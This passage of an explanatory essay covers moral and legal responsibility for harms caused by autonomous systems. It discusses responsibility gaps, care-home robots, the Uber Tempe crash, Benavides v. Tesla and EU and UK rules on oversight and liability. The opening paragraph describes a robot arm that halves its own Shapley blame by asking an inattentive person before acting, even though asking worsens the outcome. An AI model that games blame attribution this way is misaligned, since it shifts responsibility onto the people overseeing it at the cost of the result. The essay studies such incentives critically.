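Suppose she isn't watching and the arm acts without asking. The team scores 2 points less than it could, and neither party could improve the score alone, so each party's Shapley value is 1 point of blame. If the arm asks and waits instead, the team scores 3 points less than it could. The arm alone could recover 1 of these points by not asking, and she alone could recover all 3 by watching, so the arm's blame falls to 0.5 and hers rises to 2.5. The arm has halved its own blame by asking someone who isn't paying attention, even though asking made the result worse. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids such incentives, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

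*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) argues that methods based on actual causes or Shapley values put too much blame on whoever contributes more. For example, if a robot arm breaks 9 of the 90 glasses it lifts and a person breaks 2 of the 10 she lifts, the arm causes most of the breakages, although the person is twice as likely to break any glass she lifts. The paper instead assigns blame by considering how the outcome would have changed if each party had acted on the knowledge we can expect of it. The arm gets more of the blame if its sensors should have detected a wet stem that the person couldn't see. The paper illustrates this method with two case studies, but using it still requires someone to decide how much a robot should have known.

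## Whether anyone is to blame: the responsibility gap

Whether anyone is to blame rarely matters much when a robot breaks a glass, but it matters more when a robot injures a person. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes a care home whose robots help residents stand up from their chairs. The robots adapt their pressure and speed to each resident's preferences. One day Tom, a resident, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For reasons nobody can discover, this combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

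Suppose that the engineers tested the robot thoroughly, that David, the manager, chose it carefully, and that the carer who started the lift followed her training. Tom is in severe pain, yet all of these people followed good practice. A responsibility gap is a harm like this one, which seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term for machines that learn. Matthias starts from the ordinary division of responsibility, in which the operator answers for the results if a machine works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer answers for them if it doesn't. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The manual, which for a candle is only common knowledge, gives the operator control by letting him predict what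 the product will do.

No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning while in use. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents who switched the dog on had no reason to expect it. Matthias argues that such errors are not ordinary defects, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and its designers must allow them. If the machine stores what it has learned in a neural network, the designers cannot inspect and correct it the way they could a list of written rules.

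The argument runs as follows:

- Control: people are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
- Learning: some machines cause harm through learned behaviour that no human could sufficiently control or foresee.
- Machines: the machine itself can't be to blame.
- Conclusion: nobody is to blame for these harms.
- Demand: blame nevertheless seems due.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. Even if they didn't, they can't control the choices of a machine that learns from experience, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. It makes more sense to blame the commanding officer if the weapon is merely unpredictable, like a shell that may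 land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer doesn't control the choice. Sparrow thinks the weapon can't be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it.

Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so morality and law have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use autonomous weapons.

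Human approval of each act doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sparrow considers a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but relies on software to tell friend from foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. Someone who lets a robot arm lift a glass because the arm reports a good grip is in much the same position.

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish the responsibility gap from two other problems. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is to blame for dropping it, but you can't find out who. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, many people had contributed, and it was hard to establish how responsible each of them was. In both cases people are responsible, and only information about their responsibility is missing. The stronger claim about Tom is that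 nobody would be to blame even if an investigator knew everything that each person did and knew.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Lauwaert and Oimann reject the premise that responsibility requires control. Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure, and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car during the seizure, but she is still responsible because she knew the risk and chose to take it. They conclude that someone can be responsible without control if she helped cause the harm, made a deliberate decision, and had the relevant knowledge.

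In their view, this knowledge doesn't have to include the details. The owner of a self-driving car can't know when or where it will have an accident, but she knows, or should have found out, that it could hit a cyclist.

Invented figures can illustrate how much David could have foreseen. Suppose the home's robots perform 100 lifts a day and injure someone once in 10,000 lifts. David can then expect between three and four injuries a year, with about a 97% chance of at least one. He can be almost sure that a robot will hurt somebody within a year, but not that it will hurt Tom on that day.

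Matthias considers such knowledge irrelevant, because a statistic about how often machines work well is no guarantee against an error. But this standard is too strict, since drivers have no guarantee against accidents either and are still responsible for many of them.

David isn't necessarily to blame. Suppose that carers working without robots injured four residents in every 10,000 lifts, or 14 to 15 a year. David then prevented about eleven injuries a year by bringing in the robots. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness gives him a score of 0 when the alternative is lifting by hand, because the robots made an injury less likely.

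The epileptic driver example is persuasive because she seems to have imposed an unreasonable risk on others. Far fewer people would blame her if her doctors had cleared her to drive after many years without a seizure, and David's position is closer to that case. Lauwaert and Oimann can still call him responsible, because by "morally responsible" they mean only that he is a legitimate candidate for blame or punishment, even if he is never blamed or punished.

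They also accept that there may be a responsibility gap if the consequences were unforeseeable. Whether Tom's injury was foreseeable depends on how we describe it. Anyone could foresee that a lifting robot might hurt somebody's shoulders, but hardly anyone could foresee that a lawnmower would make the robot pull too hard. The broader description seems right for deciding whether David should have considered the risk at all, while the narrower one matters for deciding whether the engineers should have tested the robot next to a lawnmower.

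Both sides of this dispute use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow thinks they act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible, so if they kill civilians, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann expect most people to blame the officer who gave the child a weapon. That seems right, but recruiting a child is wrong even if the child never shoots anyone. Buying a well-tested robot to lift residents isn't wrong in itself, so we can infer little from the officer's guilt about whether David is to blame.

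### Tracing the harm to the decision to delegate

Porter accepts that sometimes no human has enough control or foresight when the harm occurs, but denies that this leaves a gap. A drunk driver may barely know what he is doing when he hits a child, but we still attribute the injury to him because he is responsible for having lost control. People who deploy an autonomous robot also choose to give up control, knowing they won't be able to foresee everything it does.

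Porter's theory depends on the difference between using a tool, as when you cook with a whisk, and delegating, as when you have somebody cook for you. An autonomous robot takes over decisions that a person would otherwise make, so deploying it is a form of delegation even if the robot has no intentions and understands nothing.

Several people take part in the decision to delegate. David hands the lifting over to the robots, regulators approve them for this use, and engineers set their goals and limits. Porter holds that the consequences are attributable to all of these people, as if they had acted personally, because they authorised the robot to act in a person's place and so accepted what it would do in their name. Just setting events in motion wouldn't be enough, since someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder.

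This principle is less convincing when the delegate is human. If David asks an experienced carer to help Tom and she loses her temper and yanks his arm, we would not treat the injury as if David had caused it personally. Porter can reply that the carer is a moral agent who bears responsibility herself, whereas the robot is a "bound" delegate, meaning that others set the terms on which it works. But even if the robot can't be responsible, it doesn't follow that David deserves to be. Porter criticises the view that makers and users of tools should absorb responsibility as part of their role, whether or not they deserve it. The delegation theory faces a similar criticism if it assigns responsibility to David mainly because no one else present can bear it.

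Porter also distinguishes attributing a harm to someone from blaming them. Attribution only means that their conduct is open to moral appraisal. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they considered the size of the risk but ignored values such as fairness, or if their purpose didn't justify the risk they imposed on others. Suppose a self-driving car hits a child because its sensors detect dark skin less well in the shade. The child suffers an injustice as well as an injury, and a safety assessment that counted only the average number of accidents would have missed the injustice.

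If David introduced the robots only to cut the wage bill, and the residents bore the risk without benefiting, he could be to blame even if he was not careless. But in Porter's example the robots help the residents and spare the staff heavy, exhausting work. If these benefits justified the risk, and everyone considered it properly, the injury is attributable to several people, none of whom is to blame. Porter has identified people who must explain their decisions, but the original argument was about whether anyone is to blame.

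The philosopher Sven Nyholm also places responsibility higher up, with the humans in charge, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argues that self-driving cars and military robots act in collaboration with humans, who are responsible because they set the machines' goals, supervise them, and can stop or change them. David and the manufacturer have this authority, because they can suspend the lifts or update the software. They therefore have a duty to act if the robots begin to hurt people, and they would be to blame for a second injury if they ignored the first. But a person in charge of a well-run team is not necessarily at fault when an accident happens.

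### Meaningful human control

If a lack of control causes the gap, designers could try to prevent it by building robots that remain under control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven say what this requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
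- Tracing: its behaviour can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

A robot can meet both conditions without anyone steering it or approving each act. Conversely, the operator from the previous section who presses a button whenever a light comes on approves every shot but has no meaningful control.

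At the care home, one of the most important reasons is to avoid hurting the residents. A robot that eased off whenever Tom winced would be tracking this reason. In the accident, tracking failed because the noise of a lawnmower made the robot pull harder, although noise is no reason to do so. Tracing also failed if David knew only what was in the brochure and the engineers had no idea what happens in a care home. It would have succeeded if one engineer had understood how noise affects the robot and accepted that dealing with this was her job.

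These conditions can prevent some gaps if designers apply them in advance. They can't fill a gap after an accident, because finding that tracking failed doesn't identify anyone to blame. But they do raise the question of whether somebody had a duty not to release the robot until it met the conditions. If the engineers had seen it react oddly to noise and sold it anyway, they are to blame, so there is no gap.

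The difficult cases are those in which the robot seemed to meet the conditions. A learning robot may respond to the right reasons in every test and then fail beside a lawnmower. Porter similarly argues that the less a system depends on explicit instructions, the less reliably it responds to human reasons, but that a weaker connection is not the same as none. Meaningful human control is therefore a matter of degree, and the two conditions don't specify how much of it is needed for blame to be fair.

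### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem is too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault.

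His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous to dismiss the accident as nothing to do with him. He owes it to the parents to acknowledge his part, explain what happened, and assure them that he took care. Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know he did nothing wrong.

Kiener defends this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when somebody fails to act on it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. In the same way, the driver's reason for guarding against accidents still applies after he has hit the child, and the next best thing he can do is answer for the accident. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver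 owes, not as a proof. His account conflicts with the common view in moral philosophy that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver's judgement was sound, so on that view he is not answerable.

AI increases the number of people in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, and Dan fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day, the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole accident, not half of it. A smaller contribution may make the obligation to answer less pressing but doesn't remove it. Answerability thus differs from the Shapley value, which gives each party a smaller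 share as more parties contribute.

In Tom's case, the engineers, testers, regulators, David and the carer may all be answerable. Kiener admits that demanding an answer from everyone is impractical, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that somebody could solve this dilemma by volunteering to answer. If David offers to meet Tom and his family and answer for what happened, they can hold him responsible without singling him out unfairly.

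Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can object that answerability isn't blame, and that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that the absence of blame is a gap only if blame is needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a responsibility gap, because nobody needs to be. He thinks that if people reliably answer for the harm they help to cause, blame isn't also needed, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault.

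This reply works better for the care home than for the battlefield. Sparrow thinks that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. In the care home, the engineers can give Tom reasons for the robot's design, and David can give reasons for using it. Nobody can justify the pull itself, but Tom can understand it as an accident. When a weapon kills surrendering soldiers on purpose, "we did our best, but it was beyond our control" hardly explains to the relatives why it killed them.

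### Whether a gap would matter

People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. This example suggests a reply to his own argument. Perhaps Tom's injury is also nobody's fault, and the feeling that someone must be to blame is a mistake. Kiener mentions Peter Königs and John Danaher as philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps are a problem.

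Lauwaert and Oimann ask what holding people responsible is for. One purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again, but if a programmer can correct the software, nobody has to be a candidate for punishment. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a wrongdoer has denied. They point out that other things, such as a funeral, can also do this. They argue only that these two purposes don't prove that a responsibility gap would be a problem, not that it would never be one.

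A limit on how hard the robot can pull would probably help Tom more than punishing anyone. But the prospect of blame affects what people do before an accident. If engineers know that "the robot learned it by itself" will excuse them, they have less reason to test the robot in noisy rooms. The threat of paying compensation can also motivate them to some extent, so the size of this problem depends partly on the law.

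How often gaps occur also matters. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical. A care home in which one injury in fifty is nobody's fault is not very different from one without robots. If nearly all the injuries were nobody's fault, residents would have good reason to suspect the home had arranged things to avoid blame.

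### Could the robot share the blame?

All of the replies so far are attempts either to find responsible humans or to show that none are needed. The gap would also close if the robot itself could be to blame.

Sparrow considers whether we could punish a machine by withholding its wages, if it had any, or by locking it up or destroying it. He thinks these would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, or make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war in place of soldiers would still put moral persons in danger.

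Lauwaert and Oimann agree that blame is pointless if its target can't be affected by it. The capacity to be affected isn't enough for responsibility, since nobody morally blames a dog for knocking over a vase, even though dogs feel pain. Lauwaert and Oimann are more open than Sparrow to the possibility of machines that feel. They imagine a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with chips that do exactly the same work. It is hard to say when the person would stop feeling pain, so they think it is premature to dismiss the idea of a robot that feels pain.

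Porter thinks that humans bear all the responsibility today, but that future robots could bear a small share alongside the people who delegate to them if the robots learned to act out of genuine regard for others.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would not be responsible. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends on how people came to have their values. On his view, a woman brainwashed into new values is not responsible for acting on them, however well she reasons afterwards. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's history of being engineered by other agents similarly undermines its responsibility.

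One objection is that parents also shape their children's values. A defender of the argument can reply that children gradually learn to question what their parents taught them. But a robot with every capacity of a moral agent could presumably do this too, so the defender has to show that the robot's origins still matter once it can question its values. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for a responsibility gap, because the more control the engineers had over the robot's values, the less plausible it is that they had too little control to be responsible for what it did to Tom.

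### Whom people actually blame

Philosophers disagree about how far people's actual reactions can settle whether someone is responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace this disagreement to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Before Strawson, philosophers usually assumed that we should first establish whether someone is responsible, such as by checking whether they had control, and only then hold them responsible. Strawson reversed this order, arguing that practices such as resentment and gratitude determine what it is to be responsible.

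If responsibility depends on control, regardless of how people feel, a survey can show only what people believe about it. A survey may be evidence about responsibility itself if responsibility depends on people's reactions, but those reactions would still have to be fitting, since toddlers would not become responsible if most people began to blame them. Oimann and Tollon found that writers who believe in the gap treat responsibility as independent of people's reactions, and they found none who combined that belief with Strawson's approach, which bases responsibility on such reactions.

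Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports an experiment by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy in Munich. They asked 940 participants to judge a human driver who used an AI assistant that spoke, an AI assistant that vibrated the steering wheel, or an instrument without AI. The AI assistants only gave warnings, and the driver made every decision.

Participants insisted that the AI assistants were just tools, yet rated them as partly responsible for what happened. They did not hold the instrument without AI responsible in this way. They gave the assistants more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when there was a crash. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Bahrami suggests that people apply looser standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to give a machine credit than blame.

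These answers may not contradict each other, because "responsible" can mean only that something helped to cause a result, and a tool can do that. But this doesn't explain why participants treated the instrument without AI differently, since its warning could help the driver just as much. They may have thought that the AI had worked something out. Either way, rating an assistant as partly responsible is a much weaker judgment than thinking that it deserves punishment.

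In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues studied cars in which a human and a machine share control. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. It had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that if juries react the same way, they may fail to hold manufacturers to a proper safety standard.

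A stop button on the care home's robot could therefore change who gets the blame. Suppose the carer has one second to press it and is slightly too late. If people judge her as they judged the drivers, they will blame her more than the robot that pulled too hard, and may not ask why the engineers gave her only a second.

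## How courts and statutes divide fault

Philosophers can leave open whether anyone is to blame for an accident, but prosecutors, juries and legislators have to decide. Two fatal car crashes in the United States show how they have divided fault between a person and the company behind a machine.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

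| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Held back from braking for one second |
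| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The design relied on her to act in an emergency, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. It braked hard only if that could still prevent a crash, not just to make one less severe. By the time the alarm sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

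Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, and records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. Her lawyers disputed part of this account, saying she was looking at work messages on a second phone while the show played on the first, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

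The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It also listed several failures by Uber as contributing factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The remaining factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

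The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Correcting either the operator's inattention or the disabled brakes alone would probably have saved Herzberg. Both would therefore probably score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of contribution, but the prosecutors treated them very differently.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. She sent the operator's case back and recommended that an expert establish what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the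 lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court put her on supervised probation for three years (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019).

At the sentencing, her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

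### Benavides v. Tesla

In the second case, on 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his own Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. The Tesla had Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

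In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett breaks down into $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes its 33% share, about $42.6 million. McGee wasn't a defendant and won't pay his share, as Reuters (2025) reported. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla's total is almost $243 million.

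The division of fault therefore had little effect on how much Tesla owed. If the jury had found Tesla only 10% responsible and awarded the same punitive damages, Tesla would still have owed $212.9 million.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Florida courts can ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under either test, they judge the product by what was known when it was made.

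Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal dispute the verdict on both tests in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that these features weren't standard in 2019, that McGee was overriding the system by steering and accelerating, and that everyone knew drivers had to stay alert. They add that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms.

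The plaintiffs reply that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). If so, Tesla was partly responsible for his overtrust. That doesn't excuse McGee completely, since even a driver who believes his car can steer itself has little reason to press the accelerator without looking.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $170 million. An association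 of plaintiffs' lawyers argued in reply that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the jury's division of fault isn't final.

### Does blame fall on the nearest human?

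The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame a human operator who had little control over it. Her term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions.

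The Tempe case fits the first half of the claim. Several people and organisations contributed to Herzberg's death, but only the person in the driver's seat was convicted.

How much control she had depends on which moment we look at. When the alarm sounded, a fifth of a second before the impact, she could do almost nothing. But a few seconds earlier she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, and she chose not to. Like the drunk driver in Porter's argument, she was responsible for having lost control.

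It was fair to blame Vasquez, but Uber also deserved blame because it had made her inattention more likely. The NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving. Uber gave her a job that few people do well for long, took away the colleague who might have kept her alert, and rarely checked on her.

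However, her conviction didn't reduce the blame a court could assign to Uber. A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, and it can convict two defendants for the same death. If Uber was treated too leniently, that was because of the decision not to charge it. Polk's letter doesn't give enough detail to judge that decision.

Benavides is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, McGee, but he was pressing the accelerator himself and so had far more control than Elish's operators usually do. The jury also put a third of the fault on the company and made it pay. The 67–33 split is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that participants blamed machines less than humans when both made mistakes, but the jury may simply have thought McGee had behaved worse.

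Two well-known crashes show that blame and cost can fall on different parties, though they can't establish where blame usually falls. In Tempe, the operator got a criminal record and the company settled with the family. In Florida, the jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, but only Tesla was ordered to pay.

### Three statutes

Legislators can settle some of these questions before an accident happens. Three recent laws do so in different ways:

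| | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | EU Product Liability Directive, revised 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word? | The car, until the time it gives the user to take over runs out | A human who can override or stop the system | No rule |
| How much attention must the human pay? | Enough to notice a request to take over | Enough to oversee the system effectively | No fixed level, but the product must be safe in foreseeable use |
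| Who pays if nobody was at fault? | The car's insurer, under an earlier Act | No rule | The manufacturer, if the product was defective |

#### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations, which the government plans to have in place in the second half of 2027. The Act applies to cars that regulators have authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so that they can step in immediately.

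Under the Act, the person who could take over driving is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she generally isn't criminally liable for how it drives. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator instead. It can be fined or lose the authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives false safety information.

The car can end this arrangement with a transition demand, which gives the user a set time to take over. Suppose it gives her ten seconds. If the car speeds through a red light after six seconds and she hasn't yet touched the controls, she has committed no offence. If she hasn't taken over after ten seconds, she loses her immunity. She can therefore look away from the road, but she must remain able to notice the demand.

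Uber's design was almost the opposite of this. It required the operator to pay constant attention and gave her an alarm only when it was too late to use. But the Act wouldn't have protected her or McGee, because its immunity covers people who are allowed to stop watching, and both were supposed to be monitoring the car. The hardest cases involve people who have to watch and don't. For ordinary driver-assistance systems, the Act does make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without monitoring. The plaintiffs made a similar complaint about Autopilot.

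The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires an insurer to compensate the victims if a car it insures causes an accident while driving itself. The victims don't need to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, but it bears the cost if nobody was.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

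These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An amending law has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules.

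Article 14 gives the human the final decision, but Douer and Meyer's button-pressing operator shows that this authority can mean little in practice. Telling people about automation bias may not help much either, since Vasquez stopped watching despite three weeks of training. The article's usefulness will depend on how strictly regulators read "effectively". If they only check that there is a stop button and a trained person beside it, they may create the kind of operator Elish describes, who is there mainly to take the blame. A design like Uber's would fail a stricter test of whether that person could realistically notice a failure and react in time, and the provider would then be at fault.

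For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Uber gave up a similar safeguard when it removed the second operator. However, two people who see the same misleading image may well make the same mistake.

Regulators can fine providers who break these rules, but Article 14 gives victims no right to compensation.

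#### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for compensation when a defective product causes harm, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale or into service after that date.

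This would help someone like Tom, the care home resident, even if nobody is morally to blame for his injury. He would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity made either point excessively difficult to prove, he might only have to show that it was likely. A robot that wrenches residents' arms when a lawnmower is running is probably less safe than they are entitled to expect.

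The manufacturer could still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. This would be hard to prove if a test with a lawnmower running could have revealed the defect. If the manufacturer succeeded, or if the robot wasn't defective, Tom would bear the loss unless another law or insurance covered it.

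Unlike the Florida verdict, the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to a victim when a third party also contributed to the harm. If a European court found the Tesla defective and valued the losses at the same $129 million, Tesla would owe the victims all of it rather than 33%, even if McGee wasn't in court. Tesla could then try to recover part of it from McGee under national law. It would still pay less than under the Florida verdict, because the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

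The injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation. Suppose somebody buys a robot arm in 2027, ignores its warning light and lets it lift a wine glass. The glass breaks because the gripper is defective. A guest cut by the glass can claim the full loss from the manufacturer, but if the owner is cut, a court may reduce her compensation because she could have stopped the arm.
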